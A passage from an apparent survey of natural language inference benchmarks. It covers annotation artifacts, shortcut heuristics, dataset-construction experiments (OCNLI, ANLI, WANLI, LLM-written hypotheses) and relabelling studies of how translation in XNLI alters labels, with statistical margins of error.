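In the antonym test, the two sentences differ by only one word, and the right answer is always contradiction. About 86% of the models' errors were answers of "entailment". High word overlap seems to have caused these errors, as it caused BERT's errors on HANS.

Despite its name, the "word overlap" test lowers overlap by adding words that are usually missing from the premise. Accuracy fell, and wrong "neutral" answers made up more of the errors, rising from 33% to 85% of all errors in one model. The models apparently treated high overlap as a sign of entailment and low overlap as a sign of neutrality. If XNLI's translations lowered the overlap, they could push a model towards "neutral" even where the meaning is unchanged.

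A poor score on the negation test is also weak evidence that a model uses negation as a clue. If the models were reacting to "not", they should have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in such errors. The additional errors were again wrong "neutral" answers, which suggests that the extra words did more harm than the negation. Comparing the two distraction tests supports this. Adding "and true is true" lowered the models' scores by 10 to 27 points, and using "and false is not true" instead lowered them by only another 3 to 10.

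Naik and colleagues also retrained one of the simpler models on examples containing "and false is not true". Its score on that test recovered to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the added phrase was about green not being red. The model had learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant words in general.

### Changing the premise

By 2022 many researchers dismissed models trained on datasets with high hypothesis-only scores. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) challenged this view. The two researchers selected SNLI test items that a simple classifier or a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain clues. One researcher then rewrote each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label, and the other checked the result by labelling it without seeing the intended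 label.

For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that ignored the premise would still answer "contradiction".

There were 50 items for each of the six possible changes of label. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs gave the new label this often:

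| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average is about 73%, compared with 16% for a simple classifier that treated both sentences as unordered words and short phrases. RoBERTa also scored about 75% on 300 edited items from a related task, in which new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

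These results show that a model trained on data full of clues can still learn to use the premise, but they don't rule out that the clues raise its score. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, 18 points more than on the edited items. The clues may explain part of that difference, although the edited premises may also be harder to interpret. The paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on neutral items that became entailed. The added details typical of neutral hypotheses may have led the model to keep predicting "neutral" for these items.

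Srikanth and Rudinger accept that models can have exploitable heuristics like those HANS exposes, but they treat a high hypothesis-only score as a warning rather than proof that a model ignores the premise.

Elazar and colleagues automated the idea and found less reassuring results on MultiNLI. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one drawn at random. The new premise is almost never related to the hypothesis, so the answer should change. Across 12 fine-tuned models, it changed only 47% to 82% of the time. On RTE, an older and smaller dataset with weaker hypothesis clues, it changed 97% to 100% of the time.

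The failures on MultiNLI may partly reflect unfamiliarity with unrelated pairs, which were rare in training because workers wrote every hypothesis in response to its premise. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, one model's score on the test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The test also can't detect a model that relies only on word overlap, which would pass because random pairs share few words but would fail HANS.

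### Models that answer from a prompt

Large language models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, have had less opportunity to learn its particular clues, and they do much better on HANS than BERT did. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS without being given any examples. The paper's fine-tuned BERT models scored 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS, where they answered "entailment" to 94.7% of items.

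The 82% falls between the crowd workers' 76% and the linguists' 97%. However, a model's HANS score can rise without the model getting better at inference. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. They found that the additions exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made the model answer "not entailed" more often. This helps on HANS, where most models answer "entailed" too often.

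*Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) includes a comparison that also favours prompting. On 1,104 diagnostic pairs, Vega v2, which led the RTE leaderboard, got an F1 score of 18 out of 100 for non-entailment, while two small prompted models scored 54 and 76. (F1 combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.) The result is only suggestive, because these systems differ in much more than whether they were fine-tuned.

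Prompting does not guarantee that a model uses the premise. Elazar and colleagues also ran their random-premise test on GPT-3. Without examples, it changed its answer on 93% of MultiNLI items. With three sets of worked examples in the prompt, this dropped to 62%, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the benchmark and memorised labels, but this would fit the 93% figure only if GPT-3 needed the examples to recall them.

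Overlap may also still matter. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models tend to be less accurate on inference pairs with lower overlap and longer sentences. The paper measures overlap by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. Longer sentences usually need more edits, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Large language models also have a shortcut that does not depend on NLI training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that they answer "entailment" more often when they label the hypothesis true based on memorized training text, even when the premise is random and the right answer is never "entailment". *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the effect to that of hypothesis-only clues, but traces it to pretraining, a model's initial training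 on large amounts of text, rather than to how workers wrote a dataset. Removing clues from a benchmark would therefore not remove this shortcut. Translation probably wouldn't either, since a translated hypothesis states the same fact, but these experiments did not use translated benchmarks.

### Contamination and disputed labels

Even if a model doesn't rely on the shortcuts, its score can mislead if its training data included the test items or if the labels are doubtful. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined both problems in *Lost in Inference*, using five English benchmarks and six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Most did poorly without examples in the prompt, but a single example helped considerably.

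Scores on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI all distinguished larger models from smaller ones. ANLI was the hardest, and no model scored above 70% on it. To build it, workers wrote hypotheses intended to fool an existing model, and the researchers kept those that succeeded. In the fifth set, αNLI, models choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of events. The two largest Llama models both scored about 85% on it, so it no longer distinguished between them. Current models are much stronger than these, so 70% on ANLI should not be taken as their limit.

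Madaan and colleagues checked for contamination by training two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and searching the training text for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in the test items. Accuracy on each full test set was almost the same as accuracy on its apparently clean items. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI did appear in the training text, but probably because their premises, which don't reveal the labels, come from public sources.

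This is good evidence about those two models, but weaker evidence about commercial models trained on undisclosed text. It does not cover the translated test sets in XNLI, which have been public since 2018.

The labels were a larger problem. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model had supposedly got wrong, and found some ambiguity about the right label in every one. One item pairs the premise that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit" with the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". MultiNLI's label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

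Those 100 judgements come from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 for each of more than 4,500 items from SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI. Relabelling its MultiNLI items with the most common of the 100 answers changed 32% of their labels and raised the largest Llama model's accuracy on these items from 64.0% to 69.7%. ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items are harder than average, so the share of doubtful labels in the full MultiNLI benchmark is presumably lower.

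Madaan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models gave to the three labels with the proportions of people who chose each one. Larger models came closer to the human proportions, but still differed from them much more than one group of people differs from another. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference, because it gives full credit for the official label and none for any other, however evenly people are divided.

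## Experiments that change how the hypotheses are written

The clues described so far seem to come from asking people to write sentences that fit a label. Lists of suspicious words cannot prove this, because careless crowd workers or some feature of English might also produce the clues. Several research teams tested this explanation by changing the writers, their instructions or the text they started from, and checking which clues remained. Most of the changes weakened the clues they targeted, but none left a dataset free of them.

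### Four sets of instructions for OCNLI

The most useful of these experiments for judging translated benchmarks involved no translation. To build OCNLI, Hu and colleagues hired 145 students at leading Chinese universities, all native speakers studying Chinese or another language. The premises came from Chinese government reports, news, novels, television talk shows and telephone calls. The students wrote hypotheses under four conditions:

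- Single: one hypothesis per label, as in MultiNLI.
- Triple: three hypotheses per label, on the theory that writers use their easiest idea first and then have to think harder.
- Encouraged: three per label, with a bonus for varied inferences and for contradictions without negation words.
- Restricted: three per label, but only one of the three contradictions could contain a negation word. The researchers made random checks and paid less for violations.

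The table lists the three words most strongly associated with a label in each set. The last two columns give the accuracy of models given both sentences, after fine-tuning on XNLI's machine-translated Chinese training data.

| Condition | Pairs | Strongest clues | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 11,986 | "any", "no", "not related" (contradiction) | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Triple | 12,328 | "any", "no", "ever" (contradiction) | 73.6% | 77.3% |
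| Encouraged | 16,584 | "any", "ever" (contradiction), "at least" (entailment) | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Restricted | 15,627 | "at least" (entailment), two words for "only" (contradiction) | 65.8% | 70.8% |

Asking writers for three hypotheses per label instead of one made the negation clue slightly stronger, although the researchers had hoped to weaken it. In the single condition, 582 of the 750 uses of 没有 ("no") were in contradictions, and its PMI was 0.83. In the triple condition, the figures were 721 of 912 and 0.88. Perhaps a writer who needs three contradictions negates three parts of the premise.

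With encouragement, 没有 dropped out of the top three, but "any" and "ever", which often accompany a negation, stayed. Under the restriction, no negation word made the top three. 只有 ("only") appeared there instead, and 179 of its 216 uses were in contradictions. Adding "only" is another easy way to make a sentence false. If a premise mentions two visitors, the writer can say that only one came. Negation may still have been a weaker clue in this set, since the rule allowed it in a third of the contradictions.

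The hypothesis-only results suggest that hypotheses written under the rules still contained many clues to the label. RoBERTa trained on about 50,000 hypotheses from all four conditions and scored 65.0% on the test set, which contains only encouraged and restricted pairs. Always answering "neutral" would score 38.1%, so the gain is about 27 points, the same as on MultiNLI. Accuracy was no lower on the writers' later hypotheses, at 64.0% on the first hypothesis for each label and 65.5% on the third. Hu and colleagues don't give a separate score for each condition, so the restricted set may still be less predictable than the single one.

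The models trained on translated data did score lower on the restricted set, with RoBERTa falling from 78.9% to 70.8%. Most of its drop came with encouragement, and the formal restriction added only half a point. Doubtful labels can't explain much of it, because other students confirmed the writer's label for 89.8% of the single pairs they checked and 88.2% of the restricted ones. The inferences may have been more difficult. But the models were also trained on a translation of MultiNLI, in which negation is a sign of contradiction, so they may have done worse partly because negation had become a less useful clue.

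Writing a benchmark in the language itself avoids translationese, but OCNLI shows that it does not by itself remove annotation artifacts.

### Changing the task in English

If composing sentences from scratch causes the clues, giving writers some text to start from should weaken those clues. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tested this with 19 professional annotators and premises from Wikipedia. They collected 8,500 training pairs with the ordinary MultiNLI procedure and 8,500 with each of four alternatives. One alternative used whole paragraphs as premises. In two others, the three answer boxes already contained text, the premise in one and a similar sentence in the other, and annotators edited it to fit each label.

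The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out pairs from each dataset, with and without the premise. The last column gives its average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, after training on the NLI pairs and then on those tasks.

| Procedure | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
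| Boxes filled with the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Boxes filled with a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |

Filling the boxes with the premise lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by 17.5 points but accuracy on full pairs by only 1.9, probably because all three hypotheses begin as the same sentence, so most of their words occur equally often with every label. The strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. Neutral hypotheses still contained more words missing from the premise than entailed ones did (4.3 on average, against 2.5), so some clues that depend on both sentences probably survived.

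For the fourth alternative, annotators saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. This produced no neutral pairs, so chance accuracy was about 50%. Hypothesis-only accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 62.4% for a two-label MultiNLI sample of the same size.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues nonetheless call their main result negative, because all four alternatives prepared models less well for SuperGLUE than the ordinary procedure did. They regard the clues as a tolerable side effect of the freedom that makes ordinary hypotheses good training data. That view is reasonable for training data, but for test sets, filling the boxes with the premise looks like an improvement. These annotators' labels would first need the independent checking that test data normally gets.

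Another approach is to find the clues during collection and ban them. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided crowd workers into three groups, who wrote hypotheses in five weekly rounds. The first group followed the ordinary procedure. For the second, linguists examined each week's data and banned five to seven high-PMI words for each label. The linguists also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's content words or using a word banned for a different label. The third group had the same rules and could discuss them with the linguists in a chat room.

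As the datasets grew, hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups, but it rose less in the two groups with linguists. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but much clearer when the researchers started from a model already trained on MultiNLI (p < 0.001). Word overlap also predicted the label slightly less well in the groups with linguists. A classifier using only overlap beat always guessing the most common label by 9.5 points in the ordinary data, 8.1 with linguists, and 6.9 with linguists and chat.

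After five rounds, the test items written under the linguists' rules without chat were harder for a model trained on MultiNLI, which scored 82% on them and 87% on the ordinary group's items. But a two-point gap already existed in the first round, before the linguists had banned anything. Models trained on the new data did no better on MultiNLI or on ANLI. The linguists' time raised the cost per pair by 31%, or 59% with the chat room, which had no measurable effect on the data.

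In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) had workers label sentence pairs instead of writing hypotheses. A program made the pairs by matching similar sentences from news articles or from Wikipedia. For another dataset, Wikipedia sentences in German, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Czech were machine-translated into English, and the program paired each with a similar English sentence. Since labelling is quicker than writing, the same budget bought about twice as many pairs.

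When sentences were paired automatically, with no one writing hypotheses, negation was no longer a leading clue to contradiction. In the paired Wikipedia sentences, the strongest clues to contradiction were "census", "population" and "2010", which reflect the topics of the articles. But word overlap became a much stronger clue to whether a pair was labeled entailment or contradiction. The researchers measured overlap as the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the news pairs with written hypotheses, it averaged 24% for entailment and 18% for contradiction. In the automatically paired news sentences, the averages were 47% and 22%.

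Workers also agreed less about the labels, and machine translation introduced errors. In one pair, Marcus Claudius abducts "her" on the way to school in one sentence and "him" in the other. RoBERTa models trained on the written news pairs averaged 56.6% across nine test sets, against 52.8% for the automatically paired news sentences and 48.7% for the translated ones. With Wikipedia text, the scores for written and automatically paired data were about equal, at 53.6% and 53.8%.

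Vania and colleagues sensibly conclude little from their hypothesis-only scores. The classifier trained on the written Wikipedia hypotheses scored only 32% on that dataset's own test set, even though "never" was a very strong clue to the label there. With fewer than 3,000 training examples, it had failed to learn this pattern.

### Writing to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI benchmark by asking workers to write hypotheses that a trained model would misclassify. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and saw how the model classified it. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first of three rounds and ten times in the others. Other people checked the hypotheses the model got wrong, and only confirmed ones went into the test sets. After each round, the researchers added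 the new data to the training set and trained a stronger model. The first model was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models.

This should filter out familiar clues. If "nobody" predicts the correct label, the model will probably choose that label and the item will not reach the test set. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set, where chance is 33.3%.

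| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| ANLI | hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |
| ANLI | both sentences | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |

Clues learned from SNLI and MultiNLI were useless on ANLI, as intended. But a classifier trained on ANLI's own hypotheses still beat chance by 8 to 18 points, so the workers had left different clues. Adversarial writing protects ANLI better against models trained on older datasets than against models trained on ANLI itself.

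In the last two rounds of ANLI, adding the premise improved accuracy by less than two points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test rather than to poor training data, and point out that the same ANLI-trained model scored about 86% on MultiNLI. The test sets for those rounds also put RoBERTa at a particular disadvantage, because they contain mostly items that a RoBERTa model had already got wrong. When both models were trained on all the available data, XLNet, which has a different design, scored 48.3% on the third round, compared with 44.4% for RoBERTa.

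Items can also be hard for reasons other than the inference they require. In a sample of ANLI items that a linguist examined, 58% required outside knowledge or additional facts, such as the fact that Rwanda has no coast. Adversarial collection also requires a good model in the language being tested, so that writers can try to fool it. Hu and colleagues could not use the method for OCNLI because there was no high-quality Chinese NLI data in 2020 to train such a model.

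### Hypotheses written by language models

A language model can write hypotheses faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting and Poliak tested how this affects the clues, and they extended the analysis in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025). They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions as SNLI's workers received, along with a third of the premises in SNLI's training set and all those in its evaluation set. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, producing 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs. For comparison, they cut SNLI down to match.

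They checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's, 83.7% of Mistral's and 92.7% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77%. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset:

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral | 80% | 86% |
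| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but they were also the easiest to guess from the hypotheses alone. Checking whether each label was correct would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Much of the difference comes from repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. It is a safe choice because people photographed doing something else are rarely also swimming in a pool. SNLI's workers used "sleeping" in the same way, but far less often. The word occurs 1,747 times in the matching SNLI data, compared with 16,281 times for "swimming" in GPT-4's. Using only the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

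The design of the experiment helps to explain the repetition. SNLI's hypotheses combine the habits of thousands of people, whereas each of these datasets comes from one model. The models also answered each prompt separately, without access to their earlier answers, so they could repeat a sentence thousands of times. SNLI's workers could notice when they repeated themselves, and their guidelines advised them not to reuse sentences. The prompt was another source of clues. "There" signalled entailment for GPT-4 and Mistral, and "sitting" and "couch" signalled contradiction for Mistral. All three words appear in the sample answers from SNLI's instructions.

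The models also wrote hypotheses in similar ways to people, replacing specific words with "person" or "outdoors" for entailment and adding purposes or friendships for neutral hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI's own, so GPT-4 apparently used the same kinds of clues as the crowd workers, but more consistently. SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with SNLI's, and Proebsting and Poliak, who read thousands of examples, found different content rather than paraphrases.

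These figures describe raw output from three models that are now old, prompted in one way. A prompt that asked for variety might have done better. The earlier *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the procedure matters a great deal. It had GPT-3 write new premises as well as hypotheses, but changed the examples in the prompt each time and had people assign the final labels.

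They began with MultiNLI pairs on which a RoBERTa model's confidence had fluctuated during training, since such pairs tend to contain fewer misleading clues. Each prompt contained one of these pairs and four others that seemed to require similar reasoning, and GPT-3 wrote five new pairs on the same pattern. To choose which to keep, the researchers ran every new pair x through copies of the RoBERTa model saved after each pass e through its training data, and computed

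σ(x) = max over labels y of SD[ p₁(y | x), p₂(y | x), … ]

where pₑ(y | x) is the probability that copy e gives to label y, and SD is the standard deviation. A high value means that the model kept changing its mind about at least one label. The researchers kept the half of the pairs with the highest values. Two crowd workers then labelled each remaining pair and could revise or reject it.

The final dataset has 107,885 pairs. A fastText classifier given only the hypotheses scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. Proebsting and Poliak used different classifiers and data, but even their simple Naive Bayes model scored at least 80% on machine-written hypotheses, so the classifier alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Because people assigned WANLI's labels afterwards, a pair containing a phrase that GPT-3 associated with contradiction did not automatically receive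 that label. Workers labelled only about 15% of the pairs as contradictions, although GPT-3 had been prompted for all three labels equally.

WANLI has clues of its own, including "second" and "was", which are harder to explain than "nobody". Its premises also help predict the labels, and a classifier given only the premises scored 42.9%. Premises can't help in this way in MultiNLI, where each one appears once with every label. In WANLI's pilot runs, workers who rewrote the drafts freely often put the familiar clues back, so Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked for minimal changes, and only 3.5% of the final pairs contain any revisions.

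Unlike most of the alternatives, WANLI also improved training. RoBERTa did better on all eight outside test sets after training on WANLI than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. Its accuracy on HANS, for example, rose from 78.1% to 89.3%. The researchers could not afford to rebuild the dataset without each step in turn, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of examples, the filtering or the human labels. They also worked only in English and started from a large human-written dataset, which most languages do not have.

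## Relabelling studies: whether the label survives translation

Relabelling studies estimate how often translating a pair from English makes its original label wrong. Speakers of the target language read a sample of translated pairs and label each from scratch, and the researchers count how many of the new labels match the ones copied from English.

This count is hard to interpret without relabelling the English originals as a control, because people also disagree with many of the labels on those. If 90% of new labels match in English and 70% match in the translation, translation probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 points of mismatch. The other 10 reflect doubtful labels and ordinary disagreement.

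The annotators should also work without seeing the inherited label. When Agić and Schluter translated SNLI pairs by hand, their annotators verified the copied labels instead of assigning new ones. Verification catches obvious errors, but an annotator who sees a plausible label may accept it without considering whether another fits better.

### What the studies found

Conneau and colleagues ran the first check on XNLI. Two bilingual annotators, without training for the task, relabelled 100 English pairs and 100 human-translated French ones. The two samples did not overlap, so neither annotator judged a translation after reading its original. The new labels matched the original labels almost as often in French as in English, and the researchers concluded that translation had preserved the relationships between the sentences. They also searched the data for labels that translation had changed,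 found one in Chinese, and inferred from the difficulty of finding it that such cases are rare.

French was probably a favourable choice, since it is close to English. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, tested Hindi and Urdu. Native speakers relabelled 200 English pairs and, in each language, 200 of XNLI's human-translated pairs. Two people judged every pair independently and reviewed their disagreements, and a third judged any pair on which they still differed. Speakers also relabelled 200 pairs per language that Google Translate had translated from English.

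Hu and colleagues took 200 pairs from XNLI's human-translated Chinese development set and mixed them with 200 pairs that students had written in Chinese for OCNLI. Five other students labelled each pair, and the majority vote became the new label. Unlike the other controls, this one compares translated Chinese with native Chinese rather than with the English originals.

*Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025) describes a human translation of XNLI's development and test sets into Myanmar (Burmese). Four bilingual people each relabelled 100 pairs in English and 100 in Myanmar. Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues (2025) report a check on 100 machine-translated RTE pairs in *skLEP*, a set of language tasks for Slovak. RTE has only two labels, entailment and not entailment.

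| Study | Text that people relabelled | Pairs | Match with the existing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | English originals | 100 | 85% |
| | French, translated by people | 100 | 83% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | English originals | 200 | 90.5% |
| | Hindi, translated by people | 200 | 66.5% |
| | Hindi, translated by machine | 200 | 80% |
| | Urdu, translated by people | 200 | 60% |
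| | Urdu, translated by machine | 200 | 71% |
| Hu and colleagues | Chinese, written in Chinese | 200 | 84% |
| | Chinese, translated by people | 200 | 67% |
| Htet and Dras | English originals | 100 for each of 4 people | 71.25% |
| | Myanmar, translated by people | 100 for each of 4 people | 63.25% |
| Šuppa and colleagues | Slovak RTE, translated by machine | 100 | 89% |

These percentages are comparable only within a study. Htet and Dras averaged individual answers, while Agrawal and colleagues used reviewed labels and Hu and colleagues used labels decided by vote. Review and voting both remove some individual mistakes. The Slovak percentage is based on two labels rather than three, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

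### Which differences are larger than chance

With samples this small, two percentages can differ by several points through luck alone. If shares p₁ and p₂ of the labels match in two separate samples of n₁ and n₂ pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For English and French, with 100 pairs each, this gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 10 points. The observed difference is 2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of French to 12 points against it. The French result shows no sign of damage, but a moderate amount could easily go undetected in samples this small.

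For English and human-translated Hindi, with 200 pairs each, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095/200 + 0.665 × 0.335/200), or about 8 points. The observed difference of 24 points is three times as large. The same formula gives the other ranges:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| English and French by people | 2 | −8 to 12 |
| English and Hindi by people | 24 | 16 to 32 |
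| English and Urdu by people | 30.5 | 23 to 38 |
| English and Hindi by machine | 10.5 | 4 to 17 |
| English and Urdu by machine | 19.5 | 12 to 27 |
| Hindi by machine and by people | 13.5 | 5 to 22 |
| Urdu by machine and by people | 11 | 2 to 20 |
| Native and translated Chinese | 17 | 9 to 25 |

The losses in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese are too large to be explained by sampling error. In Hindi and Urdu, Google's translations also preserved the labels better than XNLI's professional translations did, although the Urdu difference is only just larger than the margin of error. The 6.5-point difference between the human translations into Hindi and Urdu is within that margin, so we can't tell from these figures which language lost more labels.

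The Myanmar result is borderline. If all 400 judgements in each language were independent, the 8-point difference would have a range of about 1.5 to 14.5 points. But two people judged each set of pairs, and a badly translated pair will tend to mislead both of them. Counting 200 pairs per language instead widens the range to about −1 to 17. Still, each of the four people matched fewer labels in Myanmar than in English, by 7 to 10 points, which suggests the effect is real.

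The Chinese comparison needs a different correction because the students had a fourth option, "unrelated". The majority chose it for 8.5% of the translated pairs and none of the native ones. With only the usual three labels, many of those pairs would have counted as neutral, and some may have been labelled neutral in XNLI. If all of them were, the match rate would rise to 75.5%, and the difference from native Chinese would shrink to 8.5 points, barely outside the margin of error. Even so, pairs that look unrelated to Chinese readers are a sign of poor translation. The students also marked 22 translated items as incomprehensible, compared with four native ones.

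People rejected 9.5% of the English labels too, so a match rate of 66.5% does not mean that translation changed a third of the Hindi ones. If Hindi speakers confirm 90.5% of the labels that are still correct and none of those that translation made wrong, then translation changed 1 − 0.665/0.905, or about 27%, of the labels. The same calculation gives about 34% for Urdu, and for Google's translations about 12% in Hindi and 22% in Urdu. These estimates assume that the Hindi and Urdu annotators were as reliable as the English ones, which is open to doubt.

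### Pairs whose label changed

The clearest example comes from XNLI's human-translated Urdu. The English premise is "That was, that was a pretty scary day", and the hypothesis "It was a relaxing day" contradicts it. The translator rendered "pretty scary" as *khoobsoorat*, which means "pretty" in the sense of "beautiful". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so the right label for the Urdu pair is neutral. The fine-tuned model that Agrawal and colleagues tested predicted "neutral" and was marked wrong.

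Conneau and colleagues found a Chinese example in which translation changed the correct label. The English premise describes someone standing, and the hypothesis uses the word "upright". The translator wrote "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. The error probably went unnoticed because XNLI's translators saw the two sentences separately. The entailment held in the other languages.

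Other cases are less clear because the English label was already doubtful. In another Urdu pair, the English premise is "They didn't want to stay captive" and the hypothesis is "They had been captured at some point but wanted to escape". The Urdu hypothesis means roughly that they might be caught on some occasions but wanted to avoid it. This is a translation error, and the model answered "contradiction". XNLI labels the pair neutral, but many English readers would call it entailment, since people cannot stay captive unless someone has captured them. An annotator who rejected the inherited label might be reacting to the translation, the original label, or both.

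Htet and Dras describe where such errors came from in the first version of their Myanmar translation. Some translators took "Indians" to mean people from neighbouring India, where the text could have meant Native Americans. They also translated "the whole nine yards" word for word, and spelled the same English name in different ways, which could make a premise and its hypothesis seem to be about different people. More proficient bilinguals then revised all 10,000 sentences and rated the results. They judged 91% to have the right overall meaning and the other 9% to be incomplete, wrong or incomprehensible. If those faults were spread at random, about 17% of pairs would contain at least one faulty sentence. That makes an 8-point loss of labels plausible, because a missing detail often leaves the label intact.

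### Disagreement that translation did not cause

Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement over English labels. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate how strongly each premise supported its hypothesis in pairs from five English datasets. The disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context people saw. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), the ratings for about 20% of the pairs inspected had a substantial second cluster, so a single average would misrepresent those ratings.

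ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements per item, includes cases in which a five-person vote gave the wrong impression. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) gives the example of whether a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. On another pair, about whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", the 100 new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral.

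ChaosNLI contains SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the first five annotators had agreed. The label changed on 32% of its 1,599 MultiNLI pairs, which is only about 5% of the whole development set. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since nobody relabelled the other pairs. The disagreement reflects inattention as well as differences of opinion. Even on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and after a qualifying test and practice with feedback, workers gave the expected label only about 92% of the time.

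*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that variation in annotators' labels is inherent to understanding language and not a flaw in the data. If so, some pairs never had a single correct label for translation to preserve.

Šuppa and colleagues sorted the 11 mismatches in their Slovak check of 100 pairs by cause, and attributed six to annotators' mistakes, three to wrong labels in the English data and only two to translation. Without this sorting, a reader might have put the loss from translation at 11% instead of 2%. Two cases are too few for a precise rate, and a recent commercial translation system working into Slovak may do much better than XNLI's translators did in Urdu.

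Annotators can also look for translation errors directly, as they did for *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026). They marked the faulty words in translated test items in nine languages, recorded the type and severity of each error, and wrote a minimally corrected version. This separates bad translations from doubtful labels, which relabelling alone cannot do. It does not show whether an error changes the answer, so for NLI, annotators would still have to label each pair before and after the correction.

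### Which label XNLI uses

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) points out in a footnote that the gold labels in the released XNLI dataset are the original writers' labels, and that anyone can verify this by inspecting the files. Conneau and colleagues describe the gold labels as majority votes. The balance of the labels fits the footnote's account. Each label makes up exactly a third of the development set, as expected if every worker wrote one hypothesis per label and nobody changed the labels afterwards. A majority vote would almost certainly have upset that balance.

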